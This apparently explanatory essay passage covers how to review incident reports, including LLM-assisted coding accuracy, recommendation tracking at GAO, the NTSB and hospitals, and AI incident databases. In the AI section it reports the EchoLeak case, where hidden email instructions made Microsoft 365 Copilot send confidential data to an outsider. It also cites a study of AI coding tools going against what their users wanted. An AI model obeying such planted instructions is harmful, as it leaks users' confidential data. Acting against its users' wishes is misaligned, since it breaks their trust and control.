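Ten incidents would in any case be too few to measure agreement precisely. If a model agrees with the experts on 8 of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. With 80 agreements out of 100, it would run from about 71 to 87 per cent. Harm severity has 100 ratings, but they describe only ten incidents, and a rater who misreads an incident may get several of its ratings wrong.

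The baseline also favours the models. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If their discussion then produces the right answer, a model that is also correct 80 per cent of the time will agree with the consensus 80 per cent of the time. It will seem to beat the reviewers although it is no better than either of them. A fairer comparison would be with a third expert who took no part in the discussion.

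### Larger tests

*Automated Classification of Occupational Accident Texts Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 2,619 falls in Japanese shops and health services. The top models agreed with the manual coding 82 to 92 per cent of the time on whether the fall happened indoors, how the person fell, and which part of the body they injured. Agreement on the cause of the fall, such as ice or a step, was 73 per cent for the best model and 37 per cent for the oldest. The best model coded all the falls in about 90 minutes for $11, whereas the manual coding took at least 43 hours, worth about $730.

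Much of the confusion about causes was among the categories "other obstacles", "other" and "unknown", which nobody had defined. The manual coding was also not a very strong standard, because one physical therapist coded all the falls and a doctor reviewed only the unclear cases. They sometimes consulted information that the models did not have. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the therapist.

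People find causes hard to classify too. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled 16,118 records of AI coding tools going against what their users wanted. Its accuracy averaged 82 per cent over six questions, but was 72 per cent on the cause and 64 per cent on the severity of the damage. Two human coders agreed on the cause in only 65 per cent of cases and on the severity in 71 per cent. A better model may not help much if the categories are unclear.

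A medical example is more encouraging. Coroners in England and Wales write a report when they think someone should act to prevent further deaths. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found 37 such reports about child suicide between January 2015 and November 2023, and its staff sorted the coroners' 145 concerns by hand. In *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 read all 4,249 reports published between July 2013 and November 2023. It flagged 72 as being about child suicide, of which 62 fell within the ONS's period. The whole analysis took just over eight minutes.

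Three clinicians, who did not know the model's answers, then read the 72 flagged reports and 72 others. Their consensus matched the model on 91 per cent, or about 131 of the 144. Even if the model had wrongly flagged all 13 of the disputed reports, it would still have found at least 49 real cases in the ONS's period, well above 37. It probably found more because it read every report. The website's subject tags are missing from about 70 per cent of reports, so anyone who relies on them will overlook many cases.

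The number of cases the model missed is much less certain. It left 4,177 reports unflagged, and the clinicians checked 72 of them. If Osian and colleagues chose those 72 at random, one missed case among them would suggest about 58 in all. They do not say how they chose the 72, or how the disagreements divided between flagged and unflagged reports. The clinicians also checked only whether each report concerned a child's suicide, not how the model had sorted the coroners' concerns into 23 themes. The study is therefore good evidence that software can find relevant reports, but not that it can analyse them.

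*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested software on a harder task: extracting the safety-related concepts from 300 American aviation accident narratives and working out which had led to which. The small model tested scored at best 32 per cent for concepts and 7 per cent for the links between them. A somewhat larger model, tested on 35 of the narratives, scored 51 per cent for concepts and 35 per cent for links. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best software could do.

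Their scoring method is more widely useful. Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's items that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the model found). If a narrative contains ten factors and a model lists five of them with no mistakes, its precision is 100 per cent, its recall is 50 per cent and its F1 is 67 per cent. Nanyonga and colleagues mention an earlier study that reported about 95 per cent accuracy on causes in 50 aviation reports. Its researchers checked only the items that the models produced, so omissions could not lower the score.

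### How errors distort totals

A model that is usually right can still give a badly wrong total. Suppose that software flags 20 per cent of reports as mentioning fatigue. A hand check shows that it finds 80 per cent of the reports that really mention fatigue and correctly clears 90 per cent of the others. The corrected share is:

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14 per cent

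In a set of 1,000 reports, about 143 mention fatigue, and the software flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 that don't, so 43 per cent of the 200 flagged reports are wrong. The false alarms outnumber the 29 misses because many more reports don't mention fatigue than do.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the figure of 90 per cent came from hand-checking 100 reports that didn't mention fatigue, its 95 per cent interval is roughly 83 to 94 per cent. Across that range, the corrected share varies from 4 to 19 per cent. Coding 100 random reports by hand and finding fatigue in 14 would give a slightly narrower interval of about 9 to 22 per cent. For a reviewer who wants only one percentage, coding a random sample by hand may be the better method. Software has a clearer advantage in searching thousands of reports for a few cases, as in the coroners' study.

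Errors can also distort comparisons. If a new version of the model correctly excludes 95 per cent of irrelevant reports instead of 90, the share of reports it flags will fall from 20 to about 16 per cent. Fatigue will seem to have declined by a fifth even though it is as common as before.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. Most of these mistakes were failures to detect a real difference. With just 100 human labels and no software, the false positive rate was around 10 per cent. Statistical corrections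 also reduced false positives, but made researchers miss many more real effects.

Newer models will make fewer mistakes than these did, but how close a result was to the threshold of statistical significance explained much more of the variation in risk than the model's accuracy did. Small differences between two hospitals or two years are therefore the least trustworthy results.

### A sound procedure

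Reviewers can avoid most of these problems if they plan the checks before running the software on the whole corpus.

1. Code a random sample by hand. Two people should do this independently, without seeing the model's answers. They can use part of the sample to improve the prompt, but should keep the rest for the final test. A random sample of 200 will contain only about four examples of a category that occurs in 2 per cent of reports, so rare categories need extra cases, weighted like the targeted inspections in the previous section.
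2. Calculate the error rates for each category. An average can hide a category that fails completely. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, "other" was the weakest category for both of the models tested.
3. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings, and publish them. The Japanese study gives the dated version of each model. Reviewers should also run the model several times, because the answers can vary. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), one model's kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 over ten runs with the same prompt.
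4. Make sure that the model gets the whole report. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* used only the first 3,000 characters of each complaint. That shortened fewer than 3 per cent of the complaints, but it would remove most of an 80-page investigation.
5. Correct the totals and give a range. If the reviewers compare years or organisations, they should measure the error rates separately for each, since the style of the reports may differ.
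6. Read the passages behind each main conclusion. The model can supply a quotation for every label, which makes this quicker, but a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the label. In the aviation study, at most 59 per cent of the small model's quotations appeared word for word in the narrative, and a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant.

Reading the flagged passages can also reveal mistakes that the test sample did not. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), the model flagged more passages for several categories than expected from the hand-coded sample. One of the researchers read 60 flagged passages per category and found that some discussed a criterion without applying it. A model could make the same mistake with an accident report that discusses fatigue for a page before concluding that the driver was well rested.

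## Are recommendations carried out, and do they work?

When reviewers find a recurring cause, they often also find that somebody has already recommended a remedy. Perhaps nobody acted on it, somebody did but the change later lapsed, or the remedy is in place but does not work. In the last case, recommending it again would be pointless. To find out which happened, reviewers need a record of what was done after the earlier reports and what resulted.

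### What a recommendation register records

A recommendation register is a list with one entry for each recommendation. GAO's *Veterans* page has a recent example. In November 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to plan how it would evaluate a new programme that helps veterans avoid foreclosure. A full entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
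|---|---|
| Exact wording | "expeditiously develop a comprehensive plan for evaluating the effectiveness of the Partial Claim Program", followed by what the plan should cover |
| Owner | The Secretary of Veterans Affairs |
| Date | 10 November 2026 |
| Response | Whether VA agrees, and what it promises to do by when |
| Evidence required for closure | A finished plan that sets out the methods, the key data and how VA will use the results |
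| Status | Open |
| Verifier | GAO's staff, and then a senior executive |

The wording, owner, date and status are GAO's. The entries for response and evidence only illustrate what belongs there.

The exact wording matters because people tend to remember a recommendation as easier than it was. If the register said only "evaluate the programme", VA could hold a meeting about the programme and report the recommendation as carried out. Agreeing in advance on the evidence needed for closure prevents later arguments about whether a recommendation has been met.

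A register should also distinguish between four things that people often call "implemented". Suppose an inspectorate makes 40 recommendations. The recipients accept 36 and report carrying out 30. Inspectors check and can confirm 24. Somebody measures the results of ten of those and finds an improvement in six. The inspectorate could truthfully publish a figure of 90 per cent (accepted), 75 per cent (reported done), 60 per cent (verified done) or 15 per cent (shown to be effective).

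The last step, finding out whether a recommendation worked, is the hardest. VA could write an excellent plan, and GAO could close the recommendation, before anyone knew whether the programme was keeping veterans in their homes. GAO has asked VA to explain in the plan how it will separate the programme's effect from everything else that affects borrowers. Anyone judging whether a recommendation worked has to separate its effect from other influences in the same way.

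### Why GAO waits five years

GAO's main measure is the percentage of its recommendations that agencies have implemented five years after it made them. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, published in January 2026, reports that by the end of September 2025 agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations made in the 2020 financial year, against a target of 80 per cent.

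GAO waits before counting because agencies may need years to replace a computer system or agree on a policy with other departments. If it counted after one year, the rate would mostly measure how many recommendations were quick to carry out. The disadvantage is that the latest figure doesn't cover the 1,833 recommendations GAO made in 2025.

Before GAO closes a recommendation, its staff must verify and document what the agency has done, for example by interviewing officials, obtaining documents or searching the agency's databases. They update each entry at least once a year, and a senior executive reviews every recommendation they want to count as implemented. Partly implemented recommendations do not count, so the 77 per cent figure leaves out some progress.

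Until 2025 GAO waited only four years before measuring the share of its recommendations that agencies had carried out. That rate was between 75 and 77 per cent from 2020 to 2023, then fell to 70 per cent in 2024. In 2025 GAO switched to a five-year wait, and the rate was 77 per cent. The 2024 and 2025 figures both cover recommendations made in 2020, so the seven-point rise reflects an extra year of work on the same recommendations and doesn't show that agencies improved. To see whether agencies were getting slower, a reader would need the four-year rate for recommendations made in 2021, which GAO's table of annual measures doesn't include.

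GAO is open about the change, explaining that problems increasingly involve several agencies and that, in its historical data, the rate rises by an average of four points in the fifth year. It also notes that 77 per cent is better than the 74 per cent it had projected. However, GAO based that projection on a four-year rate of 70 per cent, as low as the 2024 figure. Adding four points to the rates for 2020 to 2023 would give 79 to 81 per cent, so 77 per cent is slightly disappointing by the standard of those years.

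### Rates and backlogs at different agencies

Newspapers usually report the number of open recommendations because it is easy to find and often large. GAO had 5,767 open in October 2025, including those addressed to Congress. According to Beecher Local's *War Department, VA have highest number of unresolved audit recommendations* (2025), the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense) had 778, far more than any other department. VA was second, and the Department of Energy was third with 163.

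These counts are a poor guide to how well a department responds. The Department of War has about three million staff, so auditors find more to recommend there. VA had 217 open recommendations in May 2026, but GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, puts VA's five-year implementation rate at 88 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the whole government.

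An agency can easily have both a high implementation rate and a long backlog of open recommendations. Suppose it receives 50 recommendations every year, carries out 44 of them before the year ends, and never acts on the other six. Its implementation rate is 88 per cent every year, but after ten years it has 60 open recommendations. A list of open recommendations contains a disproportionate number of difficult and unwelcome ones, because agencies soon carry out the easy ones.

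GAO marks some open recommendations as priorities because they could, for example, save a lot of money or fix a major programme. Its letter of May 2026 and the corresponding documents for 2023, 2024 and 2025 show what happened to VA's list:

| Period | Open at the start | Implemented | Added | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 29 | 6 | 5 | 28 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 28 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
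| 2025 to 2026 | 29 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

VA had 29 open priority recommendations in 2023 and 30 in 2026. In between, it implemented 12 and GAO added 13, so the totals alone don't show VA's progress. In the last year, VA implemented two and GAO added three, which raised the total from 29 to 30. The number implemented each year is more worrying, since it fell from six to four to two. This may mean that VA has slowed down, or that the remaining recommendations are harder.

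Many of GAO's priority recommendations to VA concern a single project, the replacement of its electronic health records, which VA has been attempting since 2017. GAO has made 18 recommendations about the project. By December 2025, VA had fully implemented two and partly implemented one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most GAO recommendations for VA EHR program remain unfulfilled*. Of the 15 still open, 12 were priorities, about two fifths of VA's priority list. An overall implementation rate of 88 per cent can hide a project in which few recommendations have been carried out, partly because recommendations less than five years old do not yet count towards the rate.

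Progress also varies at other agencies. According to Legis1, which reports on GAO's letters, NASA made no progress on its four priority recommendations in a year. The Department of Education resolved one of eight and received three more. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, implemented two of eight. GAO then added six and stopped treating one as a priority, which brought the total to 11. Calculating the number implemented from only the totals and additions would therefore give three instead of two.

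The figures for recommendations to Congress can be misread in the same way. GAO has made more than 1,150 since 2000 and has closed nearly 80 per cent, but it closes them as either "implemented" or "no longer valid", so the 80 per cent is not an implementation rate. In April 2026, 277 were still open. In the oldest of these, from 2001, GAO suggested that Congress commission a study of how the government organises food safety.

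### Judging the response

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, also uses its status categories to judge the response. It cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, so it relies heavily on publicity. Its main categories are these:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient has not finished, but its plans would satisfy the recommendation |
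| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, or is doing too little or taking too long, and the board still hopes to persuade it |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has met the aim in another way |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient has not done it, and the board sees no point in further correspondence |
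| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the board that the recommendation was mistaken or unnecessary |

The board has further categories for recommendations that recipients exceed, that newer ones replace, or that no longer apply.

The NTSB's scheme gives a reader more information than GAO's. GAO marks a recommendation "open" whether the agency is halfway through the work or has refused to do it, and the reader has to open the entry to find out which. The NTSB also gives a railway credit for finding a better solution, and stops listing it as noncompliant if it shows that the board was wrong.

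"Closed" can be misleading, however, because it includes recommendations that the recipient rejected. "Acceptable" is the board's opinion of an action, usually formed before anyone could know whether accidents had become rarer. The categories therefore measure implementation more finely, but they don't show whether the recommendations worked.

### What happened to 289 hospital recommendations

Most hospitals have nothing like these registers. In *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014) followed up 55 incident investigations from 2008 to 2010 at a Swedish university hospital. The investigations contained 289 recommendations, five of which were too unclear to code. In 2012 Wrigstad interviewed the managers who had commissioned the investigations, or their successors, about 254 of the recommendations.

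The researchers sorted these recommendations by who would need to be involved in carrying them out. A department could act on a "micro" recommendation by itself, a "meso" one needed help from elsewhere in the hospital, and a "macro" one needed somebody outside the hospital, such as a politician or a drug company.

| Level | Acted on | Not acted on | Not known | Total | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
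| Micro | 82 | 53 | 40 | 175 | 47% |
| Meso | 30 | 26 | 16 | 72 | 42% |
| Macro | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Total | 113 | 85 | 56 | 254 | 44% |

Between 44 and 67 per cent of the recommendations were acted on, depending on what happened to the 56 that nobody could account for. Even 44 per cent is a high estimate, because it includes action that managers had started but not finished, and the researchers mostly had to rely on what managers told them.

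Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that recommendations are more likely to succeed if they are "close in space", meaning that the manager's own department can carry them out. They point out that 73 per cent of the recommendations acted on were at the micro level, but so were 69 per cent of all the recommendations. The share acted on was only five percentage points higher for micro than for meso recommendations, a difference that could easily be chance. Macro recommendations were acted on much less often, but there were only seven.

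Their other principle, "close in time", concerns changes of management. The hospital had replaced one of its chief medical officers, and the successor had dealt with only three of that post's 29 investigations. New heads of department had dealt with six of 41. One manager had never heard of any of the investigations the interviewer asked about. The researchers found no proper system anywhere in the hospital for recording what had happened to a recommendation, so this knowledge was often lost when a manager left. This is good evidence that the hospital lost track of its recommendations, but weaker evidence that new managers implemented fewer of them, because the study does not compare their rates with those of managers who stayed.

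Managers were not obviously more likely to act on recommendations from longer investigations. They acted on 45 per cent of recommendations from investigations that took up to 40 hours, 37 per cent from those that took between 40 and 80 hours, and 52 per cent from those that took more than 80.

In 19 of the 50 investigations covered by the interviews, the incident had also led to changes that the investigators never recommended. One group of doctors started a small, recurring training course, which a manager thought had definitely improved matters. A register that tracks only recommendations would omit such changes, and its users might then credit a recommendation with an improvement that had another cause.

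### Why problems return

In *Investigating the investigations* (Brunton and Lawn, 2026), 15 senior leaders in Australian public healthcare described what happens after serious incidents. Their complaints were much like those of the Swedish managers, who were speaking about events of more than a decade ago. They said that the same recommendations and the same kinds of incident kept recurring. One said that nobody checks later whether the recommendations made a difference. Another had read all the recommendations and did not know what half of them meant. In some places the law keeps the rest of the investigation confidential, so staff elsewhere may see a recommendation without the events that would explain it.

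These were half-hour interviews with a small group, many of whom other participants had suggested. They also show what leaders believe rather than how often incidents recur. One leader mentioned several investigations into patients whose condition had suddenly worsened, but that is a very broad category. The interviews are better evidence about incentives. Several leaders valued investigations because they reassure families and boards that the hospital is taking an incident seriously, and one said that having done something gives the organisation some protection. An investigation can do this as soon as it is published, even if nobody carries out any of its recommendations.

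Some recommendations are hard to carry out because of how investigators write them. In the pilot study *Examining the operationalizability of findings from homicide investigations*, Nathan, Caplan and Gill-Mullarkey (2023) reread a British review of children killed by their parents and asked what a social worker could do with it. They thought criticism of mistaken reasoning could help in future cases because it can be turned into general principles. They considered criticism of how staff acted at a "pivotal moment" less useful, because only someone who knows how the case ended can tell which moment was pivotal. They examined only one review and did not test whether social workers changed what they did.

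Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, held group discussions with 12 investigators from England's HSSIB and interviewed 11 senior people at the bodies that receive its recommendations. They also read recommendations that its predecessor, HSIB, published in 2021 and 2022. In these, HSIB often asked a national body to "assess", "consider" or "review" something, and rarely specified who should do the work or what it would cost.

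The recipients objected to this vagueness. One complained that HSSIB had not shown how large a problem was or what it would cost to solve. Recipients also felt overwhelmed by recommendations from so many organisations, and one admitted that some ended up in the bin. The investigators said that they had softened recommendations after recipients called them unachievable, so recipients may have contributed to the vagueness they objected to. The investigators also said that there was sometimes no money or political will for the right solution.

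For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, many investigations stopped when they reached a cause with a practical remedy, which is one of Rasmussen's stopping points. Together with the English interviews, this suggests that cost, authority and feasibility affect a recommendation well before anyone decides whether to implement it. For example, an investigator who expects no money for a new building may never ask whether the layout of the old one was a cause.

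Peerally and colleagues propose that each recommendation should have a named senior owner, supported by a team with the authority and resources to act. They also want recipients to report again after a fixed period, such as 12 months, and a national body to merge duplicates and rank recommendations by priority. These ideas are sensible, especially the last, because a named owner with 200 recommendations will still have to ignore most of them. But nobody has yet tested whether these changes would reduce incidents.

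### Are stronger recommendations better?

Peerally and colleagues graded recommendations on much the same Veterans Affairs scale that Bowditch and colleagues used for the 300 Australian investigations. Training and new policies rank lowest, as "weak" actions. Measures that support people's memory or attention, such as checklists and software improvements, rank in the middle. Changes to equipment, buildings or processes that make a mistake difficult or impossible rank highest.

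Suppose a nurse connects a patient to an air outlet instead of an oxygen outlet. The hospital could train its staff to check the label, add the check to a written procedure, or install connectors that do not fit the wrong outlet. If a fifth of the staff leave every year, only about half of those who attended the training will still be there after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The connectors will still not fit the wrong outlet, even when staff are tired or untrained.

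Peerally and colleagues graded 36 of 39 HSIB recommendations as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. The article says the recommendations came from 22 reports, but its table lists only 11, which account for all 39 recommendations. The article gives no measure of agreement between graders.

The lack of strong recommendations is less striking than it looks. If 6 per cent of a body's recommendations were strong, as in the Australian study, a sample of 39 would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing none. Peerally and colleagues also acknowledge that a national body may reasonably recommend a policy and expect hospitals to turn it into something stronger, although their interviews suggest that this is difficult.

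The argument for the ranking is convincing, but these studies offer little evidence for it because none compares how often incidents recur after weak and strong recommendations. A simple comparison could also mislead. Hospitals may save expensive changes for their most stubborn problems, which would make strong recommendations look less effective than they are. Or well-run hospitals, which would have had fewer incidents anyway, may be more likely to make strong changes. A fair test would randomly assign similar hospitals different remedies for one problem, such as wrong connections, and count how often it recurred.

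The ranking also has clear exceptions. Even a perfectly designed connector will not help if the cause was an empty oxygen cylinder. Staff can defeat a physical barrier that gets in their way, for example by propping open a self-locking door. Training may be the right fix if a ward has just received a monitor that nobody there knows how to use.

Another difficulty is that the ranking is based on what a report recommends, not on what the recipient does in response. In 2021 GAO recommended that the Small Business Administration (SBA) write and carry out an oversight plan for its pandemic loans. This looks like a typical weak recommendation because it calls for a plan, but the SBA responded by adding controls, including automatic screening of applications and checks against tax records. In July 2025 GAO found that the tighter oversight had saved $16.6 billion by turning away ineligible or fraudulent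 applications.

The ranking is therefore most useful as a prompt for investigators. If every recommendation in a report is about training, the investigators should ask whether they have considered changing anything else. The ranking is much less reliable for scoring finished reports, and a reviewer who uses it that way should also find out what the recipients did.

### Do high closure rates reward easy recommendations?

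Auditors can meet a target for implementation by asking for less, and an agency can look responsive by carrying out the easiest recommendations first. Suppose one inspectorate makes ten modest recommendations and nine are carried out, each preventing one accident a year. Another makes ten ambitious ones and four are carried out, each preventing five. The second inspectorate's implementation rate is 40 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the first, but its recommendations prevent 20 accidents a year rather than nine.

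The investigators in England who softened their recommendations show that the pressure exists even without a target. But softening can be reasonable, because an ambitious recommendation that everybody ignores prevents no accidents. The best recommendation is often the strongest one that the recipient might carry out, and an investigator can't identify it without talking to the recipient.

The percentage of GAO recommendations that agencies implement is a poor guide to their value. GAO counts longer opening hours at call centres for student loans as one implemented recommendation, and the recommendation that led to the SBA's $16.6 billion also counts as one. GAO has estimated that if agencies implemented ten percentage points more of its recommendations each year, the extra financial benefit could be anything from $637 million to $11 billion. The range is probably so wide partly because a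 few recommendations are worth far more than the rest, so the benefit depends heavily on which ones agencies choose.

GAO reduces the problem by publishing the financial benefits of its work next to the implementation rate and by writing to agencies about their priority recommendations. It could also publish a separate rate for priority recommendations, tracking each year's new ones for five years. Hospitals could do the same for weak, intermediate and strong recommendations. The NTSB's categories also help, because a body that can publicly record a response as unacceptable has less reason to avoid making difficult recommendations.

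### How to test whether a recommendation worked

People often assume that a recommendation works. GAO reported 1,295 "other benefits" for 2025, which it does not express in dollars, and in several of its examples the benefit is that an agency has acted and that this "will" or "should" help. Longer call centre hours will probably help borrowers, but comparing how many callers got through before and after would be an easy way to check. The larger savings come closer to measuring an effect, but they are estimates, mostly from the agency concerned or another outside source. It is hard to know, for example, how many bad loans the SBA would have caught without the new controls.

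GAO cannot easily use its records to study which kinds of recommendation work. It keeps recommendations and benefits in two systems built for different purposes, and cannot always link entries in one to entries in the other. It also says it lacks data on how effective agencies' actions will be. Anyone starting a new register could avoid the linking problem by giving each recommendation a number and recording later results under it.

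Repeat inspections are the most direct way to begin checking whether recommendations have been carried out. Suppose 50 hospitals report that they have fitted new connectors. Inspectors visit 20 of them, chosen at random, and find the connectors in use at 14. This suggests that about 70 per cent of the 50 have made the change, although with only 20 visits the true figure could be from about 48 to 85 per cent.

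The inspectors should also record whether the original problem has returned. If it has returned mainly at hospitals without the connectors, the recommendation may well be sound, and the regulator should find out why those hospitals did not fit or keep them. If it is just as common at hospitals that use them, the connectors are not solving the problem, and the first investigators may have been wrong about the cause. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart if the register records only "implemented".

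Outcome data can measure how much difference a change makes, but comparing outcomes before and after is not enough. Organisations usually make changes after an unusually bad period, and the next period will probably be better whatever they do. A comparison group helps to separate this improvement from the effect of the change. Suppose medication errors fall from 12 to 6 per 10,000 doses on wards that adopt a new label, and from 12 to 9 over the same months on similar wards still waiting for it. The label then accounts for a reduction of about three errors per 10,000 doses, not six. If a hospital can't introduce a change everywhere at once, it can choose at random which wards go first, which makes the comparison fairer with almost no extra work.

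Whether a recommendation prevents rare accidents is much harder to test. If a hospital leaves a swab inside a patient once every two years on average, it has a 22 per cent chance of going three years without a case even if nothing has changed. The chance of having no cases falls to 5 per cent only over about six years. Hospitals can pool their data to get an answer sooner. They can also measure something that happens more often, such as how often the final swab count differs from the starting number. This is only a substitute, since staff may count more carefully while somebody is watching, but a hospital can collect hundreds of counts in a month.

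## What have analyses of AI incident reports found?

Public collections of AI incidents consist mostly of news stories, because few outsiders can interview the staff and examine the files when an AI system fails, as an investigator can after a hospital death. Readers can learn from these stories who was harmed and how companies reacted, but seldom why the system failed. Engineers' own records usually give a cause, but companies publish very few of them.

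### What the collections count

In June 2025 security researchers showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, send confidential data to an outsider. The recipient did not have to click on the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it, and nobody has documented any harm to a customer.

Whether a near miss like this counts as an "AI incident" depends on the definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, and Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compare what different incident collections treat as one record in *The Agent Incident Registry*.

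| Collection | What one record covers | Would EchoLeak get in? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | An event with alleged harm or near harm, linked to public reports | Yes, if the editors regard a demonstration as near harm |
| MIT's AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with new labels from MIT | Only if the AIID includes it |
| AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | An incident or controversy from public sources | Doubtful. Potential harm is enough, but an incident must also be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
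| OECD's monitor | An incident or hazard, from a group of news articles | As a hazard but not an incident, because no harm occurred |
| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability involving an AI agent | Yes, as "demonstrated" rather than "realized" harm |

Only the registry's answer is a decision that somebody has actually made. The others follow from the published definitions.

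These choices greatly affect the totals. By the end of July 2026, the AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards in September. One of that month's entries was a warning from China's spy chief about AI and national security, which few people would call an incident. The MIT tracker relabels the AIID's records, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

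The registry is narrower than the others, covering only events that involve AI agents and other autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to 2026. One person chose or settled the labels and another checked all of them, but the checker could see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

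### Classifying harm and classifying cause

Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. Both belong under physical injury in a classification of harms, but an engineer needs to distinguish them because a better stop sign detector would have prevented only the second.

Most labels on AI incidents describe harm. The scheme used by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. MIT's "domain" scheme also classifies incidents by the kind of harm. News reports usually give enough detail to apply either scheme.

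MIT also has a "causal" scheme, but it records only whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after release. The two vehicle accidents would probably get identical codes. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme comes closer to what an engineer needs, since coders use it to record a technical cause and mark it as "known" or "potential". They attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". That may be right, but they could not tell from public sources whether, for example, the developer had given poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

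The AIID hosts several of these schemes because reasonable people may classify an incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. To interpret a quoted share of AIID incidents in a category, a reader therefore needs to know which incidents were labelled and whether people or software labelled them.

### What the news-based studies found

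The AIID's editors publish a summary of new records every three months. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 that they added from May to July 2026 into ten groups:

| Theme | New records |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, official and journalistic documents | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
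| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
| Privacy, reputation and other fake media | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or bad personal advice | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public bodies, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns readers not to treat these numbers as a measure of how often each harm occurs, and the political group shows why. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and then work back through earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo, and 14 of those are in the political group. Without those 14, the group would fall from second place to joint sixth.

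The dates can also mislead. Fewer than two fifths of the 148 events happened in the quarter when the editors added them, and the editors date two to 2020. Judging by the numbering in Atherton's earlier roundups, the editors added about 101, 108 and 109 records in the previous three quarters. The Kosovo search alone accounts for more than a third of the rise to 148, so the rise is less alarming than it looks.

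One way around the lack of technical detail is to study something journalists report well. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used the AIID to study what people and companies did after an incident. They downloaded 962 incidents with 4,743 reports and classified each incident by whether the system's developer and deployer were known, and by who was harmed. They then looked closely at the 48 incidents with a "response", which usually means a company responsible for the system had publicly acknowledged what happened.

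Only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have had a response since the editors began to tag responses in 2023. Richards and colleagues expected companies to be more accountable when their identities were widely known, but found no such pattern. Incidents often led to few or no formal responses when a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. Deepfakes by unknown people led to the strongest demands for new laws. The researchers also found tentative evidence that organisations that suffer harm get a more serious response, such as a formal investigation, than individual users, who may get a blog post.

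The deepfake result does not show that anonymity leads to accountability. An unknown scammer is very unlikely to issue a statement, so the public turns to lawmakers. The low response rate is also uncertain, because editors can tag only the responses they or their contributors find, and a company may have apologised to a victim in private. With only 48 incidents, a few missed responses could change the comparison between organisations and individuals. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and they do not assume that their patterns hold for AI incidents in general.

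Researchers can also use the database to check whether developers warn about the right risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a page that describes a model and, ideally, its risks. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in about 53,000 of these the developer had not filled in the details the template asked for. Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards, from which the researchers drew 2,863 distinct risks. They compared these with 967 risks from academic work and with 869 AIID incidents, using a language model to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the same categories.

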